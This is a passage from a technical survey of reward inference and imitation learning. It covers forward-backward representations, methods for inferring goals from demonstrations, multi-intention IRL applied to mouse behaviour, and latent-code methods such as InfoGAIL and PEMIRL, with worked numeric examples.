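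*Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) restates the guarantee that Touati and Ollivier proved. If the approximation is exact and every $\pi_z$ is optimal for its own $z$, then $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for any reward that depends on the state. In general, an exact factorisation needs vectors with about as many entries as there are states. With shorter vectors, the usual guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) states this version for both successor features and FB. This version also assumes that training has succeeded, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

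### What happens outside the span

We can split any reward into a weighted sum of the features and a remainder that is uncorrelated with all of them in the training data. The remainder has no effect on $z$, so it does not affect the robot's behavior. This is why task D in the earlier example got a reward of zero everywhere.

Suppose a customer also dislikes cups passing over a sleeping cat, and no feature measures this. If the cat's position is unrelated to the laptop's, the least-squares fit only makes the penalty per step slightly larger, and the robot carries cups over the cat. If the cat usually sleeps beside the laptop, the fit assigns part of the cat's penalty to the laptop. The robot then keeps cups away from the cat until the cat moves, and after that it avoids the laptop unnecessarily.

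The value of policy $\pi_z$ for the true reward is

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{r-\phi^\top z_r}(s,a).$$

FB supplies the first term, and the second is the value of the remainder. One method in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) learns the second term while the agent acts, and adjusts $z$ to increase the sum. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* that this requires interaction with the environment. It also requires rewards, which a demonstration does not contain. We cannot calculate the remainder from a demonstration alone, or even tell whether there is one.

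### From a demonstration to weights

Pirotta and colleagues train an FB model once per environment and then use it to imitate new demonstrations. They compare several ways of finding $z$, none of which requires further reinforcement learning.

The most direct way is to fit $z$ to the expert's actions. The algorithm looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_z(a_t\mid s_t),$$

that is, for the policy under which the recorded actions are most likely. Behaviour cloning has the same objective but searches over all the parameters of a policy network. Here the search covers only the entries of $z$, and every candidate is roughly optimal for some reward. A single demonstration can therefore say a lot about what the expert would do in states that it does not show. This method needs recordings of the actions as well as the states.

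Another way is to treat visits as rewards. If $\rho_e(s)$ is the share of the demonstration spent in state $s$, the reward is $\rho_e(s)/\rho(s)$, so it is high where the expert spends more time than the training data do. The formula for $z_r$ then becomes very simple:

$$z = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[\frac{\rho_e(s)}{\rho(s)}B(s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_e}[B(s)].$$

The algorithm only has to average the backward vectors of the states in the demonstration.

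The ratio can be very large in rare states. If the expert spends 1% of the time in a state that makes up 0.01% of the data, that state's reward is 100. A state with 50% of the expert's time and 25% of the data has a reward of only 2. A regularised version uses $\rho_e/(\rho+\rho_e)$, which can never exceed 1. The two rewards become 0.99 and 0.67, so the rare state still has the higher reward, but by a much smaller margin.

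A third approach, feature matching, is to find the $z$ whose policy collects the same discounted features as the expert did. This works without knowing the expert's weights, because two policies with the same successor features have the same value for every reward in the span of the features. Pirotta and colleagues match the features from every state along the demonstration, since averaging over starting states can hide differences. For example, a policy that keeps switching between two states and one that never moves can have the same average visits. A variant of this method uses the Bellman equation instead of adding up the features the expert collected.

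The last method follows the demonstration by setting $z$ at every step to the backward vector of the state that the expert reached ten steps later, rather than looking for a single $z$. This can reproduce behaviour that is not optimal for any fixed reward on states, such as going round in a circle. However, it provides no policy to use after the recording ends, and it does not infer what the expert wanted.

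The tests covered 21 tasks with simulated robots and mazes. An expert trained on the task's reward gave one demonstration, and the score was the imitator's return as a percentage of the expert's.

| How the method finds $z$ | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fit to the expert's actions | 68.2 |
| Visits as rewards | 68.8 |
| Visits as rewards, regularised | 68.5 |
| Match features | 50.9 |
| Match features with the Bellman equation | 59.1 |
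| Follow the state ten steps ahead | 76.6 |

Ordinary behaviour cloning scored 30.9. The best standard method, which gives the expert's samples a reward of 1 and trains a new policy, scored 70.0 but took about seven hours per demonstration. Averaging the backward vectors took less than five seconds, and fitting $z$ to the actions took about a minute. These times exclude training the FB model, which is done once per environment.

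The moving-target method lost its lead when the imitator started from different states than the expert. A more lasting limitation, which Pirotta and colleagues acknowledge, is that an imperfect FB model may prevent optimal performance even with unlimited demonstrations.

### A two-state counterexample

Treating visits as rewards confuses where people spend time with where they want to be. Wantlin and colleagues construct a simple environment in which this leads to the opposite of what the demonstrator wants. The demonstrator starts in state 1, where it can stay or try to leave, and it tries to leave at every step. Each attempt has a 50% chance of moving it permanently to state 2.

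With a discount factor of 0.5, state 1 still takes up most of the demonstrator's discounted time:

$$(1-\gamma)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{2}+\frac{\gamma^2}{4}+\dots\Big) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2} = \frac{0.5}{0.75} = \frac23.$$

State 2 takes up the other third. If these shares are the rewards, the best policy is to stay in state 1. Wantlin and colleagues attribute the mistake to the missing partition function.

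The mistake occurs in this environment only if the discount factor is below 2/3. At 0.9, state 1's share is 18%. The mistake can also occur at higher discount factors if escape is harder, but at 0.99, each escape attempt would have to succeed less than about 1% of the time.

#### Dividing by the data frequencies

The following check does not come from either paper. Wantlin and colleagues use one-hot backward vectors and treat the resulting $z$ as the reward. But $z_r = \mathbb{E}_\rho[rB]$ multiplies each state's reward by its share of the training data, so with one-hot vectors we must divide $z$ by that share to recover the reward. Dividing gives $\rho_e/\rho$, the reward that Pirotta and colleagues define.

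Suppose the training data come from an agent that chooses at random between staying and trying to leave. It leaves state 1 with probability 1/4 per step, so at the same discount factor, it spends $0.5/(1-0.5\times0.75) = 80\%$ of its time in state 1.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's share of time | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Share of the training data | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Inferred reward | 0.83 | 1.67 |

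State 2 now has the higher reward, so the best policy is to try to leave, and the error disappears. Asadulaev and colleagues support using this ratio by showing that, when the FB factorisation holds, the ratio between a policy's visits and the data's is a weighted sum of the backward features. The reward is then in the span of those features, so projecting it onto them does not distort it.

However, the division corrects the error here only if state 1 makes up more than two thirds of the training data. With equal shares, the rewards are 1.33 and 0.67, and the robot stays in state 1 again. Equal shares are realistic because exploration methods often target unfamiliar states, which spreads the data more evenly.

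Pirotta and colleagues also average the visits without discounting and leave out the starting state. A ten-step demonstration then spends only about 10% of its time in state 1 on average. Even with equal shares in the training data, the rewards are 0.2 and 1.8, so the robot tries to leave state 1. The counterexample therefore shows a weakness of treating visits as rewards, but it doesn't show that the published method fails in this environment.

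In the earlier example of ten routes past two spots, the division has an effect similar to that of the partition function. If the training data come from people without a goal, those people pass spot A nine times as often as spot B. A demonstration that passes both then gives B nine times the reward of A. But any other place that only this route passes gets as much reward as B, so the method does not single out B as the goal.

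#### Actions avoid the problem

Fitting $z$ to the actions avoids the two-state error, because the demonstrator always tries to leave and a policy for staying in state 1 never would. The inference does not depend on the discount factor, the training data or whether the attempts succeed. In about one in a thousand demonstrations, the first ten attempts all fail and a ten-step recording contains only visits to state 1, but the actions still show that the demonstrator wanted to leave.

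Feature matching also gives the right answer when visits are averaged over many demonstrations. The policy of trying to leave would produce shares of two thirds and one third, which match the observed shares, while the policy of staying would produce 100% for state 1. Because feature matching compares predicted visits with observed ones, spending a long time in a state does not by itself count as wanting to be there.

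This also limits what the comparison between FB and contrastive inverse reinforcement learning shows. Wantlin and colleagues calculated FB's $z$ from the states in the demonstration, by default by averaging the states' backward vectors. Their demonstrations also included actions, but they did not test fitting $z$ to those actions.

In the experiments by Pirotta and colleagues, the two methods had almost the same average score but did well on different tasks. In the mazes, where the goal is to reach a place, fitting to actions scored 76.5 and treating visits as rewards scored 69.9. For a simulated cheetah, fitting to actions scored 44.4 and treating visits as rewards scored 61.3. The cheetah experts are rewarded for how they move, so most states in the recording show the desired behaviour, and averaging them is reasonable.

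### Which rewards to train for

An FB model can return only policies that it has learned, so its designers must choose which weight vectors to train it on before they know what goals people will have. They usually draw each weight vector $z$ at random, with every direction equally likely.

Bendib and colleagues argue that most of these random tasks teach the agent little. An agent's body and environment limit what it can do, so its possible behaviours may differ along only a few directions in feature space. If $z$ has $d$ entries and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the behaviours along direction $i$, the variance of the return between policies is on average

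$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\lambda_i.$$

If the behaviours vary along five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average variance is 0.1 with 50 features and 0.01 with 500. Good and bad policies then earn nearly the same return on most practice tasks, so errors in the learned values can easily hide the difference.

They fix this by making practice tasks from the recorded data. To make each one, they cut out a piece of a trajectory, add up its discounted features and scale the result to length 1. This improved performance by an average of 20% across several environments and methods.

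This way of computing $z$ is a discounted version of treating visits as rewards. Bendib and colleagues note that, of all unit vectors, this $z$ gives the trajectory the most reward, but the trajectory is not necessarily optimal for that reward. In the two-state example, the demonstrator would earn more by staying in state 1. This is not a problem when the aim is to generate practice tasks, because a task only has to be worth learning, whether or not the recorded agent was pursuing it.

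Ollivier treats choosing the features as an optimisation problem. If we assume a probability distribution over future rewards, we can train the features and policies directly to maximise expected return. He shows how to do this for rewards that vary independently from state to state (white noise), rewards that change smoothly along trajectories, and rewards at a few scattered places.

Projecting a reward onto the features is optimal on average if rewards are white noise. The part of the reward outside the features' span is then equally likely to be positive or negative at any state, whatever the part inside the span is, so $z^\top\phi$ is the best guess for the whole reward. This is not generally true for other distributions. Suppose every customer wants the cup at exactly one of 1,000 spots, and each spot has a different vector of 100 features. The projected reward is spread over many spots,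 but $z$ still identifies the right one. A robot programmed to assume that each customer has a single goal could go straight to that spot instead of optimising the projected reward.

A mixture of reward distributions should be more likely to include what people want. Ollivier warns that training only on dense random rewards, such as white noise, tends to produce features that are too narrow.

Asadulaev and colleagues cite evidence that, even with a well-trained model, the formula for $z_r$ can return a poor policy when the model's family contains a better one. They start from the formula's result and adjust $z$ to increase the estimated return, which they calculate by reweighting the recorded data according to how often each policy would visit each state. They report improvements on several benchmarks without new interaction. Like the least-squares fit, this method needs a reward or goal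 that is already known or has been inferred from the demonstration by some other means.

### Beyond weighted sums

With a linear encoding, the label for the sum of two rewards is always the sum of their labels. Functional reward encoding, which Frans and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns labels without this restriction. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that a penalty limits how much information the encoder can put into the label $z$, which pushes the encoder to keep what many rewards have in common. After training, the encoder stays fixed while a policy learns to act on its labels.

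The encoder could, for example, learn to represent the earlier preference for a half-full cup with one number. But its input is a sample of rewards, which a demonstration does not provide. We would still need something like the visit ratio to produce those rewards, and a better encoder would not correct mistakes in them.

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier proposed auto-regressive features in 2024. These keep the FB framework but calculate $z$ in stages, so the features for each stage can depend on the results of the previous ones. Suppose a café has 1,024 spots in 32 areas of 32 spots each. A linear encoding needs 1,024 features to represent every single-spot reward exactly. With two stages, the first 32 entries of $z$ can identify the area and the next 32 the spot within it, so 64 entries are enough. A customer who likes two spots in different areas would be harder to represent this way. Cetin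 and colleagues found that these features helped moderately, mainly on tasks that require spatial precision and tasks unlike the behaviour in the training data.

Some aims cannot be expressed as a reward on states and actions. Suppose a customer wants cups divided evenly between two counters, and the state does not record where earlier cups went. If one counter has a higher reward, the best policy puts every cup there. If the rewards are equal, an even split is optimal, but so is putting every cup on the same counter.

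Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, address such aims by adding an entropy bonus to FB. The family then includes policies with different degrees of randomness. The direction of $z$ represents the reward, and its length controls the randomness, from completely random at length zero to almost deterministic near length one. They prove that an ideal model contains a nearly optimal policy for any aim that is a differentiable function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The theorem does not specify the $z$ for that policy, so the method has to search for it.

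In *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) pursue one of these aims, matching a demonstration's visits, without a reward or a $z$. They criticise methods that treat a demonstration as a list of goals to reach one after another. If a demonstration shows only two positions of an object, a robot might throw the object to the first because that is fastest, and then be unable to move it to the second. Their method plans with a learned model of the environment and uses optimal transport to compare the whole planned path with the whole demonstration. Optimal transport finds the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, and here the distance between two states is the estimated number of steps between them. This makes the robot less short-sighted, but the method doesn't represent a person's preferences in a form it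 could reuse in a different environment.

### Learning features from other agents

FB learns its features from how the environment works. Features could also be learned from behaviour, because things that many people make an effort to seek or avoid are good candidates. A learner could then use what it learned from earlier customers to infer a new customer's goal from fewer demonstrations.

PsiPhi-learning, which Filos and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with recordings of several agents whose rewards are unknown. It assumes that all the agents share the features $\phi$, while each agent $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and successor features $\psi_k$. Training makes each agent's recorded actions likely, given the action values $\psi_k(s,a)^\top w_k$. It also rearranges the Bellman equation for successor features to recover the features themselves:

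$$\phi(s,a) = \psi_k(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi_k(s',a')\big].$$

For the direct route to the table, the successor features are (0.9, 2.71) at the first step and (1, 1.9) at the second. Subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first gives (0.9, 2.71) − 0.9 × (1, 1.9) = (0, 1), which is correct because the first step takes time but does not pass over the laptop. Filos and colleagues call this inverse temporal difference learning. The same $\phi$ has to satisfy the equation for every agent, so the method cannot fit separate features to each agent. The learner can also reuse the other agents' successor features to choose its own actions, as Barreto and colleagues do with stored policies.

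BASIS, the method in *Basis for Intentions* (2022), starts with successor features learned from past experience. For a new demonstrator, it adjusts both the weights and the successor features to make the demonstrator's actions likely. If the earlier features suit the new task, most of the change is in the weights, and the method can recover the reward and the policy quickly. Otherwise, it can also change the features, but then it has more to learn from the same few demonstrations.

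This flexibility is useful because we usually cannot know in advance whether the features cover what the demonstrator wants. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) makes this point about feature matching, and learns the features during imitation instead of fixing them beforehand. The idea is that features that can distinguish many kinds of behaviour can probably also represent the expert's reward. The experiments support this for the tasks tested, but it remains an assumption for any new demonstrator. If none of the earlier customers minded cups passing over the cat, the learner is unlikely to develop a feature for this from their behaviour.

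## Goal variables learned from unlabelled demonstrations

Suppose the café has only its recordings, without goal labels, a reward formula or a list of features. A learner must then find both a label for each recording and the function that defines what the labels mean. The usual approach is to explain the recordings with a few rewards or policies, or with a family of them that takes a code as an extra input.

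The difficulty is that people with the same goal can pursue it in different ways. Suppose two drivers heading for the same town come up behind a truck, and one overtakes on the left and the other on the right. A code that separates these drivers represents their manner of driving rather than their goal. The difference matters when conditions change. If roadworks close the left lane, a driver who used it out of habit will overtake on the right, while one who cares about staying on the left will wait. A system that mistakes the first driver's habit for a goal will also wait.

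### Grouping demonstrations by reward

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues treated the problem as a form of clustering in 2011. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this approach and build on it. It assumes that each demonstration comes from one of $K$ rewards, where the researcher chooses $K$. It then uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit models with hidden variables:

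1. Give each of the $K$ groups a different starting reward and an equal share $\rho_k$ of the demonstrations.
2. Work out the policy $\pi_k$ that the behaviour model predicts for each reward.
3. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that it belongs to group $k$:

$$\gamma_k = \frac{\rho_k \prod_t \pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j \rho_j \prod_t \pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

4. Refit each reward to all the demonstrations, weighted by $\gamma_k$, and set $\rho_k$ to the average of $\gamma_k$.
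5. Repeat from step 2 until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose a recording contains three actions. The "sink" policy gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the "window" policy gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.504 and 0.06, so if each group has half of the recordings, this one belongs to the sink group with a probability of 89%. The algorithm then gives it a weight of 0.89 when refitting the sink reward and 0.11 when refitting the window reward. If the window group had three quarters of the recordings, the probability that this one belongs to the sink group would be 74%.

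The result depends on the starting rewards, because EM only improves the solution it already has. Two groups that start with the same reward and the same share of the demonstrations get the same updates, so they never separate. The method also needs several demonstrations per goal. If every customer wanted a different spot, each group would contain one recording, and the grouping would add nothing to ordinary IRL. Like other task numbers, the group numbers do not cover new goals.

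In 2012, Choi and Kim removed the need to choose $K$ by using a Dirichlet process mixture, which allows any number of groups. They still assumed that every reward was a weighted sum of known features. Bighashdel and colleagues kept the flexible number of groups but learned the features with a neural network. The groups share this network, but each has its own weights on the network's outputs. This is a linear reward factorisation with learned features, in which the group index selects the weights.

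The prior probability that a demonstration belongs to an existing group $k$, or to a new one, is

$$p(k) = \frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad p(\text{new}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha},$$

where $M$ is the total number of demonstrations, $M_k$ is the number of other demonstrations in group $k$, and $\alpha$ controls how readily new groups form. With $\alpha = 1$ and nine other recordings, six for the sink and three for the window, the tenth has prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

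The algorithm decides whether to start a new group by comparing the existing rewards with a newly initialised one. Suppose the recording has eight steps with five possible actions each, and the new reward makes all actions equally likely. If both existing policies give each recorded action a probability of 0.1, the recording is $(0.2/0.1)^8 = 256$ times as likely under the new reward, and the probability of a new group rises from 10% to 97%.

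Bighashdel and colleagues tested the method on 32 × 32 grids where the reward for a square depended on the colours of its neighbours. There were between one and six reward functions, with 16 demonstrations of eight steps for each. Fixing the number of groups at two or five made imitation worse when this was too many or too few. The adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number, but they still require someone to choose $\alpha$. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values produced fewer groups and higher values produced more, and both increased the error.

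These tests also suit a shared network. Three features are enough for all six rewards, because each reward assigns the same three values to the same three kinds of square in a different order. Customers who care about unrelated things would be a harder test.

Clustering cannot determine whether the two drivers have different goals. If one reward values both ways past the truck equally, each recording has a probability of 1/2. If there are instead two equally large groups, one with a reward for the left lane and one with a reward for the right, each recording still has a probability of 1/2, because half of the drivers are in the group that always produces it. The likelihood is therefore the same with one group or two.

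If each recording shows five trucks and each driver chooses the same side every time, a single reward gives a recording a probability of 1/32, while two groups still give it 1/2, so the algorithm will separate the drivers. The drivers do differ, but the algorithm has found only a consistent difference in behaviour, which could be a habit rather than a goal.

### Intentions that change during a demonstration

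A person or an animal may also pursue several goals in a row. Ashwood and colleagues developed dynamic inverse reinforcement learning in 2022 for animals whose goals change as they become tired, full or curious. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, describe its reward as a weighted sum of a few maps, each of which assigns a value to every place:

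$$r_t(s) = \sum_k w_{k,t}\,m_k(s).$$

The learner infers both the maps $m_k$ and the weights $w_{k,t}$, which change gradually over time. For example, as a mouse drinks, the weight on the water map can fall while the weight on the home map rises. The maps replace the known features in a linear reward. Researchers must still choose the number of maps and how quickly the weights may change.

Zhu and colleagues replace gradual change with sudden switches between $K$ intentions, each with its own reward. They assume that the probability of the next intention depends only on the current one, and learn these probabilities along with the rewards. The algorithm is again EM, but it calculates the probability of each intention at every step rather than once per demonstration.

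Zhu and colleagues tested this on recordings of mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. For mice with restricted access to water, a model with two intentions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They named the intentions "thirsty", whose policy led to the water, and "tired", whose policy led to the entrance. Their method predicted the mice's actions better than dynamic IRL did. They take this as evidence that the mice switched suddenly between intentions, but in a simulated test their method did better even with only one intention, so part of its advantage probably comes from how it fits a reward.

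In another experiment, nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The working spout changed after a mouse had chosen well for long enough. The method found three intentions. In the first, the mice returned to a spout that had worked and left one that had not (86% correct choices). In the second, they chose at random after a failure (64%), and in the third, they switched spouts regardless of the outcome (56%). The external reward was water throughout, so these intentions look like different ways of seeking it, whereas those the same algorithm found in the labyrinth look like different goals.

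#### The closed-form reward step

Sheng and colleagues' Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model (PRISM) uses a recurrent neural network to determine which intention is active. The network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, so unlike a model that tracks only the current intention, it can represent a switch that becomes more likely as frustration builds up. At each step, the network gives intention $k$ a weight $f_k$, and the algorithm multiplies this by $\pi_k(a\mid s)$ and rescales the results to add up to one.

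Both PRISM and the method of Zhu and colleagues then calculate each reward with a formula that Kalweit and colleagues introduced in 2020. If people choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, the difference between two Q-values is the difference between the log-probabilities of the actions. Substituting the Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a)-r(s,b) = \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} - \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,b\big]\Big),$$

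where $V(s') = \max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The difference in reward is whatever part of the preference the later states do not explain. Suppose a mouse turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. The log-ratio is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If turning left leads to places that are worth 1 more after discounting, the immediate reward for turning left is 0.39 higher.

The algorithm solves these equations for all actions in a state by least squares. When there are several intentions, it fits each one by weighting every recorded action by the probability that the action belongs to that intention. This method is fast, but PRISM requires a finite set of states and a known or estimated transition model. Zhu and colleagues also provide a version that learns from samples without a transition model.

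#### Held-out likelihoods

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated grid, the mouse labyrinth and BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings of people controlling a robot arm. In the grid, an agent heads for one corner but becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier. PRISM predicted the agent's actions best. It also had the lowest error in the value of the learned behaviour for giving up, at 5.60 compared with 6.74 for a single reward. For heading to the corner, PRISM's error was 2.40 and a single reward's was 2.06, although Sheng and colleagues claim that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions.

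On the other two datasets, the log-likelihood of held-out actions rose with every added intention:

| Number of intentions | Mouse labyrinth | BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

With three intentions in the labyrinth, PRISM scored −0.65, and an earlier method that adds a short history to the state scored −0.73. If these are averages per step, which seems likely from their size, PRISM typically gave a recorded action a probability of 52%, compared with 48% for the earlier method.

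These scores may be too high, because the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse is taking. Suppose the mouse always turns left under one intention and always turns right under another. The network can then select the intention that matches the action it was given, and that action gets a probability of 1 without having been predicted. If the held-out score uses the network's output from the same step, adding intentions could raise the score without improving prediction. A fairer test would give the network only the current state and what happened before the action.

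For BridgeData V2, software sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM separated approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments, which are phases that many tasks share. The "carry" intention doesn't specify where the object should go, so a robot would still need to infer the goal of the whole recording.

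Researchers still have to choose the number of intentions. Sheng and colleagues used three for the water-restricted mice, partly to allow comparison with earlier work, and Zhu and colleagues used two for mice from the same study. On BridgeData V2, the score kept improving beyond four intentions, but the segments became too short to interpret.

### Codes that can be predicted from behaviour

Instead of sorting recordings into groups, a learner can train one policy with a code as an extra input. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, start from generative adversarial imitation learning. In this method, one network $D$ learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the policy's, while the policy learns to make them hard to distinguish. Adding a code to the policy's input is not enough, because the policy can ignore it. InfoGAIL therefore rewards the policy when another network,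 $Q$, can work out the code $z$ from the policy's behaviour. The policy and $Q$ minimise

$$C - \lambda_1 L_I - \lambda_2 H(\pi),$$

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\tau\sim\pi(\cdot\mid z)}[\log Q(z\mid\tau)] + H(z).$$

Here $C$ measures how easily $D$ recognises the policy's behaviour. It is the average log-probability, over that behaviour, that $D$ assigns to the policy being the source. $H$ is entropy, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms. $L_I$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the behaviour, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

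Suppose the code has two equally likely values, so its entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the policy behaves the same way for both, the best $Q$ can do is give each a probability of 50%, and $L_I$ is $\ln 0.5 + 0.69 = 0$. If $Q$ gives the right value a probability of 90%, $L_I$ is about 0.59. The policy therefore scores better when it behaves differently for the two values, as long as both behaviours still resemble the demonstrations.

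Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL on 80 recordings of a person overtaking on the left or on the right in a driving simulator. They gave it a two-valued code but no labels for the sides. The learned policy overtook on a different side for each value, and $Q$ assigned 81.9% of the recorded states and actions to the correct side. Ordinary clustering reached 55.4%, and a convolutional classifier reached 90.8%. Without the code, imitation learning produced a policy that overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left.

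This code represents how a driver overtakes, since both sides are ways to get past the same car. It selects a policy, not a reward, so we can't tell from it whether a driver would change sides if necessary. The codes can also be continuous. In a related test on taking a bend, Li and colleagues set a two-valued code halfway between its values, and the car took a path between the inside and outside lanes. When overtaking, a code halfway between the values for the two sides could put the car behind the one it is trying to pass.

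InfoGAIL also has to be given the frequency of each code value. Suppose 90% of drivers overtake on the left, but the two code values are set to be equally likely. If the policy always goes left for the first value, it must go left 80% of the time for the second to match the drivers, so the code no longer clearly identifies the side.

Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their policy maximises

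$$\mathbb{E}[\log D(s,a)] + \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(z\mid s,a)] + \lambda_H H(\pi),$$

where $D$ now estimates the probability that a pair came from the policy's imitations or the demonstrations, with training arranged so that a higher first term means better imitation. The middle term rewards behaviour that reveals the code.

They tested it on a simulated arm that reaches for targets. When the code had as many values as there were targets (two or four), each value led the arm to a different target, so the code stood for a goal. A continuous code, which doesn't require knowing the number of targets in advance, led the arm to both targets when there were two, but to only two of them when there were four.

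With a single target and two code values, the arm reached the target by two different paths. The code came to represent the path only because it had more values than there were targets. Hausman and colleagues consider this a useful way to discover alternative solutions. But the expert had reached the target in only one consistent way, and Hausman and colleagues had thinned out the recordings to give the policy more freedom. A learned code can therefore represent a difference that no demonstrator showed.

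### Learning a reward that depends on the code

For a robot that must cope with a rearranged room, a learned reward is more useful than a learned policy. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced PEMIRL, which learns a reward $f_\theta(s,a,z)$ and a network $q_\psi(z\mid\tau)$ that infers the code from a demonstration. The reward network takes the place of the unknown $h$. The objective is

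$$\max_{\theta,\psi}\ -\mathbb{E}_z\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_E(\tau\mid z)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau\mid z)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\tau\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid z)}[\log q_\psi(z\mid\tau)].$$

For each code, the first term penalises differences between the demonstrators' trajectories and those that the maximum-entropy model predicts from the reward. The second term favours predicted trajectories from which the code can be inferred. Without it, the reward network could ignore $z$ and learn a single reward for all demonstrators.

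Computing the partition function for every code would be difficult, so PEMIRL trains a policy alongside the reward and uses the policy's trajectories instead. It also infers codes from the demonstrations and uses them as its sample of tasks, so it does not require the frequency of each code as an input.

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on a point moving through a maze, a four-legged robot, a sweeping task and an arm that pushes objects. They report that it could infer the reward for a new task from a single demonstration if the task was structured like those in training. The reward network can learn how the reward changes with the code, so PEMIRL, unlike clustering, does not need several recordings of exactly the same goal. It does need recordings of enough different goals to learn this relationship, demonstrators who follow the maximum-entropy model, and a reward network that can represent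 $h$.

A code that changes the reward may still represent how a demonstrator acts rather than what they want. Suppose the code has two values and all drivers want to reach the same town, but some overtake on the left and others on the right. One reward can explain both habits if the code ignores the side. If the code records the side, PEMIRL can learn one reward for the left lane and another for the right. Both solutions match the demonstrations, as they did with clustering, but the mutual information that the second term is meant to increase is $\ln 2$ higher when the code records the side. The objective therefore favours treating a habit as a separate reward.

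Yu and colleagues define success more strictly, requiring the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. If the driver only wants to reach the town, overtaking on either side is optimal, so a reward for using the left lane fails their test. That reward reproduces every recording, but it also produces the wrong behaviour at the roadworks.

### Intentions from video

All of these methods learn from recorded actions as well as states. Videos of people contain neither actions in a form that a robot can use nor rewards. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, learn from such recordings with an intention-conditioned value function. $V(s,s_+,z)$ is the successor measure, or discounted visits to an outcome $s_+$ from state $s$, of the optimal policy for intention $z$. They approximate it by a product, as in forward-backward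 representations:

$$V(s,s_+,z) \approx \phi(s)^\top T(z)\,\psi(s_+),$$

where $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(s_+)$ are learned vectors and $T(z)$ is a matrix that depends on the intention.

The training algorithm does not try to find out what the person in the video wanted. It picks a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ and an intention $z$, and estimates whether the step was a good one for that intention:

$$A = r_z(s) + \gamma V(s',z,z) - V(s,z,z).$$

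$V(s,z,z)$ is the value of $s$ under the intention's own reward. A step with negative $A$ has less influence on the learned values. With a weighting parameter of 0.9, for example, it counts one ninth as much as a step that helps. A video of someone moving a cup towards the sink can therefore improve the estimates for the sink, even if the person was taking it to the tray.

This method still relies on a known reward factorisation. Ghosh and colleagues choose the set of intentions in advance, and in their experiments each intention has a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state and 0 elsewhere. The code is a goal because they define it that way. However, the set includes states that an agent would only pass through, such as "beside the truck in the left lane", as well as destinations.

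Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the approximation has a total squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ for each intention, a weighted sum of the features $\phi(s)$ can represent the value of any reward under those intentions, with a squared error of at most $\varepsilon\sum_s r(s)^2$. The bound does not cover policies for intentions outside the chosen set. The estimate of $A$ is also too optimistic when outcomes depend on chance, because a lucky outcome looks like the result of a good choice.

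They report that the learned features helped later reinforcement learning, including when they came from videos of agents with different bodies or from YouTube videos of Atari games. The later learner received the features and a reward for its new task. These results are evidence that a system can learn how the world works from unlabelled videos, but not that it can infer the goal of the person in a video.

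### Separating the task from the manner

Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, assume that all the demonstrators are doing the same task and try to learn how their ways of doing it vary. They want to produce new behaviours that still accomplish the task, such as running at 2 metres per second after seeing demonstrations only at 1 and 3 metres per second.

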